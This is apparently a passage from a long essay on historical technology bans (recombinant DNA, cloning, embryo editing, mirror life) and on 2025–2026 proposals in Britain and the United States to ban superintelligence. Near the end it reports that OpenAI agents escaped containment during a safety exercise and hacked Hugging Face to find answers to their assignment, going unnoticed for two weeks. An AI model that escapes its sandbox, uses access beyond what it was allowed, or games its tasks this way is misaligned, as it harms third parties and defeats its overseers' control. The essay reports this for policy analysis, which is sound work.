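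The moratorium was to last until an international meeting could assess the risks. That meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month later. According to *Trust in Science*, which compares Asilomar with the later debate on gene editing, the meeting refined the ban and partly lifted it. The full pause had lasted seven months.

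Containment rules replaced the moratorium. Scientists were to plan containment as part of every experiment and make it as strong as the estimated risk required. The Asilomar meeting sorted experiments into classes and matched each to a level of containment. The barriers were both physical, such as sealed cabinets, and biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The meeting still advised against a few experiments, including cloning genes from the most dangerous germs.

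No breach of the pause ever became public, although any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have broken it and nobody was inspecting them. A laboratory that did so would have gained a lead of a few months at most, and could not have published the results without revealing the breach.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, turned the Asilomar advice into guidelines in 1976, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. In 1977 scientists in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a loop of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material. After Science reported the breach, they had to explain it at a Senate hearing, but their published result stood.

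Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent for a short pause on AI, because scientists paused work on recombinant DNA even though it was valuable. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, less than two years after signing the letter. But the scientists who stopped expected to start again soon, and they had a good idea of what would make the work safer. They could also weaken their bacteria without spoiling the experiment. Vinge, by contrast, expected that any restriction strict enough to make an AI safe would also make it much less useful.

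### Cloning people

A human clone would be a later-born twin of the person who supplied the DNA. Human cloning became a realistic prospect in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the clone of an adult sheep. Many governments soon banned reproductive cloning, which means implanting a cloned embryo to produce a baby. Britain banned it in 2001. The United States has never passed a federal ban, though some states have.

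In 2001 the UN General Assembly agreed to begin work on a treaty against reproductive cloning, which no government defended. But some governments also wanted to forbid therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone embryos for their stem cells and never implant them, while others considered it promising medicine. By November 2004 the Assembly's legal committee had given up on a treaty and settled for a declaration.

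The UN General Assembly adopted the nonbinding Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on governments to prohibit every form of human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. China and India voted against the declaration, although both opposed reproductive cloning (United Nations, 2005). The British delegate said the Assembly had missed its chance to ban reproductive cloning, and blamed governments that would not let others permit therapeutic cloning. Singapore's delegate said the original plan had been "hijacked". Several countries immediately said they would ignore the declaration, according to VOA's *UN Approves Non-Binding Resolution on Cloning*.

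Governments that wanted the wider ban therefore helped defeat a narrow treaty that everybody claimed to support. They had a practical reason to want the wider ban, because once laboratories can make cloned embryos, implanting one is a fairly small step. Anyone drafting a treaty on superintelligence must also choose whether to forbid precursors, and each one forbidden may give more governments a reason to vote against the treaty.

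Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never allowed an independent DNA test. In 2009 the fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos said he had implanted cloned embryos in four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy. The main consequence for both was lost credibility. A DNA test could quickly expose a false claim, since a clone's DNA would match the donor's, but a real clone whose parents said nothing would look like any other child.

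The difficulty of cloning probably protected the norm against cloning humans as much as law did. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. A doctor with a similar success rate would need hundreds of human eggs and many women willing to risk miscarriage, which would be hard to arrange in secret.

### He Jiankui's experiment

Doctors already edit genes in patients' ordinary body cells, and the patients' children don't inherit those changes. Heritable editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change can pass to every later generation. CRISPR, a tool that finds and cuts a chosen stretch of DNA, made heritable editing practical to attempt after 2012.

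As in the 1970s, scientists talked informally, published a call for restraint and then held a conference. The first international summit on human gene editing concluded in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to alter embryos for reproduction until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. China already had a guideline against doing so, as *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* explains.

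He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, broke the norm anyway. *Making sense of it all*, an article on the ethics of the case, quotes the findings of an official investigation. He Jiankui organised a secret team in June 2016, and from March 2017 used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. The men had HIV, and the plan was to give their children a gene that would protect them from the virus. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team sent healthy people to take the blood tests in their place. Two of the women became pregnant and had three babies between them.

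The authorities began investigating only after He Jiankui announced the first births in November 2018. Several American scientists had known of his plans or of a pregnancy. Some had urged him to stop, but none had raised the alarm publicly, although Joy's code of conduct would have required it.

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two collaborators received lighter sentences. Chinese law had no specific offence of making gene-edited babies, so the court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally. The maximum sentence for similar conduct was 10 years in Britain and 20 in France. He Jiankui was free by April 2022, according to The Scientist's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*.

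The court said the three had acted for "personal fame and gain", which partly explains why they were so easy to catch. A scientist cannot become famous for secret work, so the chance of detecting one who seeks fame is close to 100 per cent. Colleagues can also take away the gain by responding with disgust instead of prizes, though He Jiankui seems to have misjudged how they would respond. This deterrence would work much less well on a clinic that sold edited embryos to private clients, or on a company that used a forbidden AI system to trade shares, because either could profit without making its work public.

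A few months after the announcement, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too. He first proposed to treat women with HIV who did not respond to medication, then turned to inherited deafness. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison of national rules on reproductive technology, he was in touch with at least one couple who might benefit. But he had announced his plans openly, and he did not go ahead without the Russian government's approval, which he never received.

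China then turned its guideline into law. In May 2020 it added an article to the Civil Code barring research on human genes and embryos that endangers health or offends ethics, as *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes. That December it made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

The norm against heritable genome editing has since become stricter in law, but the reasoning behind it has weakened. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that Chinese guidelines of July 2024 still forbid any clinical research on heritable editing, but would allow regulators to consider it once the safety problems are solved and society broadly agrees. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved such work from its "prohibited" category to "currently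 not permitted". A norm that rests mainly on safety will lose support as the method gets safer, unless its defenders have another reason for it.

### A ten-year moratorium and the companies

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted stronger laws. They also wanted institutions to deny offenders academic and financial rewards, and suppliers to deny them equipment and materials. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quotes David Barrett, who runs one of the three, saying there is "no compelling medical need" for heritable editing. These organisations have their own interest in a moratorium, because their members develop treatments for people already born, and a scandal over edited babies could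 damage public trust in those treatments. They repeated the call in November 2025 in response to reports of commercial projects, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

Three American start-ups had taken an interest in editing embryos by then: Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. The last two soon closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that by September 2026 the company was trying to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

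The main obstacle to these companies in the United States is a clause of about 100 words that Congress has added to its yearly spending bills for roughly a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial with edited embryos. Ben Hurlbut, a scholar of science and society, said in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) that the clause has "held a line" while people discuss whether the ban should be permanent. But Congress must renew the clause every year, and Manhattan Genomics said it was lobbying to change it.

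A company could also go abroad. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist and entrepreneur Max Berry said that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in another country within 12 to 24 months. The three organisations think it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, while Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States.

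Patent owners also restrict gene editing. The Broad Institute licenses several of the leading editing tools and forbids licensees to use them for heritable editing of humans. A maker of AI chips could put a similar condition in its sales contracts, though someone would still have to find out how each buyer was using the chips.

Editing human embryos remains unreliable. CRISPR may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result does not show that the other cells are sound. Newer methods make fewer mistakes. One, base editing, changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, and researchers had tried it on human embryos by 2026 (*Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, The Irish Times). A newspaper column reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes scientists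 who privately think it is time to relax the rules but are mostly too timid to say so in public.

If many scientists feel the same way, the norm could weaken suddenly, as the taboo on geoengineering research did after 2006. Laws would then matter more, and countries are still passing them. Japan's parliament passed a law against gene-edited "designer babies" in July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

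### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things generally use only one form of each. For example, the amino acids in human and bacterial proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would have right-handed amino acids, and all its other molecules would be reversed too.

Such a bacterium might be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

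In December 2024, 38 scientists explained this danger in Science and asked researchers not to build mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They also asked funders not to pay for the attempt. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the project. This is almost exactly the relinquishment Joy described.

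Mirror life does not exist yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years and describes the policy discussion as still emerging. According to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), some scientists are pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. No treaty mentions mirror life, though the Biological Weapons Convention would already forbid making it as a weapon.

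Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, quotes the biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title, but reports that preventing mirror life is proving difficult. One difficulty is deciding which research to stop. Mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, and they cannot reproduce. But a mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the cell's machine for making proteins, would let chemists produce such medicines cheaply and would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Some supporters of a ban would forbid only the finished organism, while others would also forbid some of the research leading to it.

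Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist, explained the Collingridge dilemma to Undark. A new technology is easy to control while little is known about it, but by the time people understand its effects, it may be too widespread to change. Mirror life is still easy to control, with few specialists and no industry. Like mirror life, superintelligence does not exist yet, but the companies that might build it are already large.

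Only a well-funded laboratory with rare skills could break the norm on mirror life today. It would need large amounts of mirror-image chemicals, so suppliers might notice unusual orders. If they did not, the first sign of a breach might be an unexplained infection, and whoever built the organism could be among the victims. A scientist who believes the warnings about mirror life therefore has almost no reason to break the norm. One who thinks the danger is exaggerated is more likely to break it, and fines or prison would matter more to that person than the warnings do.

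### Weak demand and slow work

A sceptic could reply that these norms have held because few people wanted what they forbade and nobody could supply it quickly. The medical demand for heritable editing looks small. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 diseases, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to parents who would pass on the disease to every embryo. Another estimate put the number of such couples at up to 200 in India for one blood disorder, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

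But the sceptic must admit that some people were tempted by cloning and embryo editing. He Jiankui found eight couples, Zavos found four women willing to carry cloned embryos, and investors have put money into editing companies. Demand could also grow far beyond rare diseases. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that heritable editing is "only for enhancement", and joked or guessed that 99 per cent of the people in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing could produce them soon, because intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing.

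Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped organise the meeting, wants smarter children partly because he thinks AI will probably destroy the world and hopes such children would have a better chance of preventing it. Vinge described both AI and biological enhancement as routes to superhuman intelligence, and a ban on superintelligent machines would give people like Benson-Tilsen more time to pursue the biological one.

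Customers cannot break these norms by themselves, because they need a specialist to do the work. In cloning and editing, most of the able specialists depended on universities, journals, grants or medical licences, and risked losing them if they broke the norms. A private company with its own money is harder to pressure in this way, which is why the start-ups worry the scientists who want a moratorium. AI companies are even harder to pressure, because they already employ much of the field and pay for their own research.

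Slow results have probably done even more than weak demand to help the ban on gene-edited babies hold. A child edited to be cleverer would take about 20 years to grow up and compete, so a country that kept the ban would have plenty of time to see the results and respond. Breaking a ban on AI could bring gains within months. Lawmakers can also act after someone breaches a gene-editing ban. China passed its criminal law after the three edited babies were born, and the breach had not put anyone outside a few families at risk. A law against mirror life or superintelligence would have to prevent the first breach.

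## The 2025 statement and the British and American bills of 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 had called for a pause on training the largest AI systems, published a one-sentence demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. Within a year, members of the British and American legislatures had put forward bills with the same aim. The demand did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or what would happen to someone who broke it, so the bills' drafters had to decide both.

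### The Statement on Superintelligence

The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should stay in place until two conditions are met. Scientists must have reached a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, instead describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would fit the announcement's definition but not the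 preamble's.

The two conditions address different reasons for a ban. Scientific consensus is enough for someone who fears only losing control of the machine, while the public support condition also protects people who object to being second-best. Both conditions are a minimum, since the signers did not promise to support development once the conditions are met.

More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it. They included five Nobel laureates and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed.

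The signers wanted different things. Bengio said that to "safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must work out how to design harmless AI systems, which implies a temporary ban. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari thought it "completely unnecessary". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, although a rule that forbids a machine until its builders meet a condition is a moratorium.

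The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. In the poll, 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that, because people who didn't support unregulated development might still want a regulated race or have no opinion. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence, though it is easier to endorse waiting when nobody mentions the downsides.

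An obvious criticism of the statement is that it doesn't say who would enforce the prohibition. The biologists who called for a pause on DNA experiments in 1974 could stop much of the work by stopping their own. None of the signers the institute singled out runs a leading AI company, so they were mostly asking other people to stop. The statement also doesn't say who would judge whether a broad consensus exists. Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about the danger, so a government would have to decide how many dissenters there could be before a consensus was no longer "broad".

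The omission probably helped the signers agree. Governments that all opposed cloning babies failed to write a treaty against it once they began arguing about what else to forbid. If the statement had proposed an inspectorate with police powers, either Bannon or Rice might not have signed it.

### How the bills reached Parliament and Congress

British campaigners had been preparing a law for months. In January 2026, a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns against superintelligence, then drafted a bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the bill as a first step towards an international agreement.

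Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, quotes the bill's purpose, to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* opens with the same words, apart from a comma. The provisions described below come from ControlAI's draft, and some details may have changed before the bill reached Parliament.

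Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before releasing its text. They introduced it on 23 September, and it became S. 5493 in the Senate.

An earlier, more cautious American bill would have prepared the government to decide on a ban without imposing one. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI systems, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The programme's staff would have helped Congress judge whether superintelligence was likely. According to the text on Congress.wiki, they would also have drawn up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

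### Power or intelligence

ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It defines an AI system as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, and neither definition includes a test of intelligence.

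Under this definition, a machine that could solve every open problem in mathematics but threatened nobody would be legal. A program that adapts as it spreads and disables the army's communications might count as a superintelligence, even if it could not hold a conversation. The definition addresses the fear of losing control much better than one based on test scores would. It is less useful to people who object to machines surpassing humans, unless a court read "displace" to cover a government that had gradually handed over its decisions to machines.

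A test of power also depends on the defences a system would face. If the police and the army improved theirs, a system that was illegal one year might be legal the next, even if its code had not changed. No inspector can run a realistic trial of whether a system could defeat the British state. The drafters therefore had a reason to add rules about precursors, which inspectors can measure before the system is finished.

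Sanders and Casar defined the systems they wanted to ban by both intelligence and power. According to the summary they published with their announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so a builder could not evade the ban by switching off one ability. Separately, it covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

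The definition had narrowed by the time they introduced the bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, a system now has to exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The alternative test covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A machine exactly as good as people at everything would have met the first test in the summary but not the first test in the bill.

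Sobel had earlier tried another definition in an amendment to a different bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three, which makes this definition harder to meet than the one in ControlAI's later draft.

The White House made the word "superintelligence" vaguer while legislators were trying to define it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that President Trump intended to call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?*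 (2026). Courts would still apply the definition in the law, but a voter who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence could now reasonably think this means programs like the one that drafts their emails.

### What the bills restrict on the way

ControlAI's draft divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants. A resource is a measurable input essential to building a superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list compute as a resource and could add others. The draft sets no cap on compute, but the main suppliers would keep a register of their customers, recording how much compute each one used and for what, and any supplier who suspected a crime would have to report it. Banks already do something similar to catch money launderers.

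A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money or other financial assets
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

Each counts only if the system can do it independently, which includes cases where a person merely follows the system's directions or plays a "nominal or perfunctory" part. Wintermute, the AI in *Neuromancer* that hires a hacker to free it, would not be exempt from this rule just because a person carried out its plan.

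Developers would have to take precautions against improving the four precursor skills, by filtering their training data and not rewarding the forbidden behaviour. They would also have to manage other abilities that might improve these four as a side effect. This duty could apply widely, because a model that gets better at finding faults in software also gets better at breaking into it. A company might be unable to sell a better programming assistant without improving a precursor skill, and programming is one of the main things its customers pay for.

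An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The only one named in the draft is automated AI research, in which AI systems choose hypotheses, design experiments or train other models. This is close to the step Good thought would start an intelligence explosion. Pursuing it deliberately would be a crime even if no superintelligence resulted.

The draft covers automated research only if the AI system shapes the goals or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore avoid the rule by paying an employee to approve whatever the system proposed. The wording about a nominal or perfunctory human role applies only to the section on skills, so a court might have to accept the employee's approval. Copying that wording into the section on accelerants would be an easy fix.

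Sanders and Casar went further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) examined the text of their bill, which lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions.

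The British draft would make it an offence to improve a dangerous skill, while the American bill would make it illegal to have a system with one. A British company could probably keep selling its existing model but might not be able to train a better one. An American company might have to withdraw its existing model too. Because the American bill covers possession, it could also apply to someone who had downloaded a capable open model to a home computer.

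The American bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which its sponsors define as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations (FLOPs). A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach the limit, but 10,000 of those chips would need less than 12 days. The limit is clear, and an inspector could check it from a company's chips and records. The Tinkers in Vinge's *The Peace War* learned to get around this kind of limit by doing more with less.

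The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who favoured weak rules. The ban on superintelligence would have no end date and no condition for lifting it, so ending it would take a new law even if scientists reached the kind of consensus the 2025 signers wanted.

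### Whether the definitions already catch today's models

The strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, can prove famous theorems but do less well at office work. Whether they "beat human cognitive performance" depends on which humans they are compared with. A leading model would outperform an average adult on most written tasks, since the average adult cannot translate Finnish, write a compiler or prove a new theorem. It would outperform the best specialist in each field on far fewer tasks.

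| Test | What a system must do | Do the best public models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good's definition of 1965 | Far surpass everyone at every intellectual activity | No |
| Announcement of the 2025 statement | Outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Probably not |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks | Arguably yes |
| Their bill, test of intelligence | Beat human performance in most domains or tasks | Yes against an average adult, probably not against specialists |
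| Their bill, test of power | Be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | No sign of it |
| Their bill, precursors | Show any one of six traits | Yes |
| ControlAI's draft | Be able to seriously damage British security by overcoming the authorities | Probably not |

On precursors, Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the sponsors' list of forbidden traits. It also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. It is debatable whether that means AI "greatly" accelerates the work, but a system with any one of the other traits would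 be illegal anyway.

ControlAI's definition is harder to apply, mainly because of the word "circumvent". In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than a thousand of them had escaped containment during a safety exercise and were looking for answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A prosecutor could argue that agents able to do this unnoticed can also circumvent the police and the intelligence services. On the public evidence, the defence has the better case, because stealing answers from a company falls far short of seriously damaging a country's security. The incident leaves little doubt that current systems have the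 first of the four precursor skills.

Sanders and Casar might welcome a law that covers existing models, since they think the companies have already gone too far. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of "medical breakthroughs". If the precursor clause applied as written, many of the general models medical researchers use would be illegal until someone removed the forbidden traits. Nobody has shown how to remove the ability to deceive from a system that can write fiction or play the part of a customer.

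### Recklessness and punishment

Both bills would punish reckless builders as well as deliberate ones. Without such a rule, a company could say it had only wanted a better product and had built superintelligence by accident.

Under ControlAI's draft, a person is reckless if there is a substantial risk that their work will produce or help to produce a superintelligence, and they ignore the risk or go ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not. Suppose a company trains a new programming model and its tests show a large improvement at breaking into networks. The court would presume that the risk was substantial. If the company had also skipped a required precaution closely connected with that risk, that would establish recklessness unless the company produced evidence to the contrary.

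Extra precautions would count in the company's favour only if they were meant to prevent a superintelligence from being created. The court would disregard measures for managing one afterwards, such as a secure building or software that monitors the model. Much of what AI companies call safety work consists of such measures.

The draft also bars anyone accused of deliberate development from arguing that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind", however much people might lose by waiting for those benefits. An exception for peaceful purposes, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, would have covered nearly every company trying to build a superintelligence.

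An individual could face up to life imprisonment for developing a superintelligence or for deliberately pursuing automated AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further fines for each day it carried on. The court would also confiscate the model, its training data and its hardware, and normally order their destruction.

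The fine alone would often be too small to deter a company. If a company expected a forbidden system to earn it an extra year's turnover, and the fine were a tenth of its turnover, it would profit on average unless its chance of being caught were above 91 per cent. Prison would probably worry its directors more. Under the draft, judges would have to consider how much control each offender had, so a chief executive should expect a longer sentence than a junior engineer.

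Lying to the government about compute or precautions, or obstructing an inspector, would carry a sentence of at most two years, which would do little to deter someone who already risked life in prison. The draft partly makes up for this by offering lighter treatment to offenders who report other people's crimes before they come under investigation. It would also give whistle-blowers a secure, anonymous channel and make retaliation against them a crime. These protections would make it less of a sacrifice to report violations, as Bill Joy wanted scientists to do.

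In America, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compared with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In their summary, they also threatened companies with "the corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company. Dissolution would deter a firm more than a fine would, but it would be harder to impose on a company whose systems hospitals and government departments use every day, because those institutions would lose the systems.

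### Inspectors and borders

The Home Secretary would enforce the British law and could delegate the work to another public body. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test any AI system. They could also forbid the company to watch or record the tests, so that it could not train its next model to pass them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been reluctant to demand surprise inspections, partly because they would have to accuse another government. The Home Secretary could send inspectors to a British data centre without doing so.

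If an AI system's precursor skills approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order its developer to stop work for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the developer had obeyed every rule. This would let the government act before a breach, which matters because the first breach might leave nobody able to enforce the law. It would also give one minister great power over an industry, although the minister would have to explain each renewal to Parliament.

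The law would bind the British government as well as companies, so ministers could not legally build a superintelligence in secret for the army. But the Home Secretary would then be inspecting projects run by cabinet colleagues, and a separate inspectorate would be better placed to do that.

In the American bill, the new department would do most of the enforcement. According to Roll Call, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and would need final approval before releasing it to the public. After the pause, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department. Officials would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A trained model is a file that fits on a few disks, so destroying it works only if nobody has kept a copy.

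Neither country can forbid the work abroad. The British draft covers an activity only if a substantial part of it takes place in the United Kingdom, and it explicitly excludes work done wholly elsewhere. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so researchers there who designed a system and trained it in an American data centre could probably face prosecution. If the company moved those researchers to California, the law would no longer apply to what they did there.

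Vinge described this weakness in 1993, and the drafters clearly knew about it. Their bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. Sanders and Casar would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, and use export controls to slow other countries down in the meantime.

### The British government says no

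On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government declined to support it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers had not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask him to change his mind. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

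Sobel has written that he is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. More parliamentarians seem ready to ask for regulation than for this particular ban. The group is still a small share of the two Houses, which together have well over a thousand members.

The Commons listed the bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for Friday 13 November, but such a listing does not guarantee a debate. Ten Minute Rule bills usually wait behind bills from MPs who won a place in a ballot, and when time runs out a single MP can block a bill by shouting "object". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* noted that private members' bills very rarely become law. Sobel's bill had little chance without the government's help, and Britain still had no ban on superintelligence in December.

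### Congress and the companies

The American bill was also unlikely to pass when Sanders and Casar introduced it, because Republicans controlled Congress and Trump opposed strict regulation. On the day of the September announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that it would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

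Democrats won back control of Congress in November, but the bill will expire with the old Congress in January 2027. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would resemble the rule of the Turing Registry in *Neuromancer*. But Reason reported that the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. AI companies already use their own models in research every day, so Casar would have to decide how much help from AI counts as recursive self-improvement.

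The heads of AI companies have asked for rules, but not for this ban. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that, on the day Sanders presented the bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. According to Casar, some people in the industry objected to a compulsory pause in America without an international agreement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic still opposed a pause in November, although by then he was promising short delays of his own.

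Sanders pointed to the companies' earlier promises and complained that none of the companies had done much to back them up. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if they could not make a dangerous system safe, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. An advantage of a law is that a company could not revise it when a rival caught up, as Anthropic did with its own policy in February 2026.

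Some of the companies' employees were more willing to support a ban. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed the bill and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These few endorsements suggest that an inspectorate could find informants inside the laboratories, though they do not show what most employees think.

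### A lawsuit to stop the work

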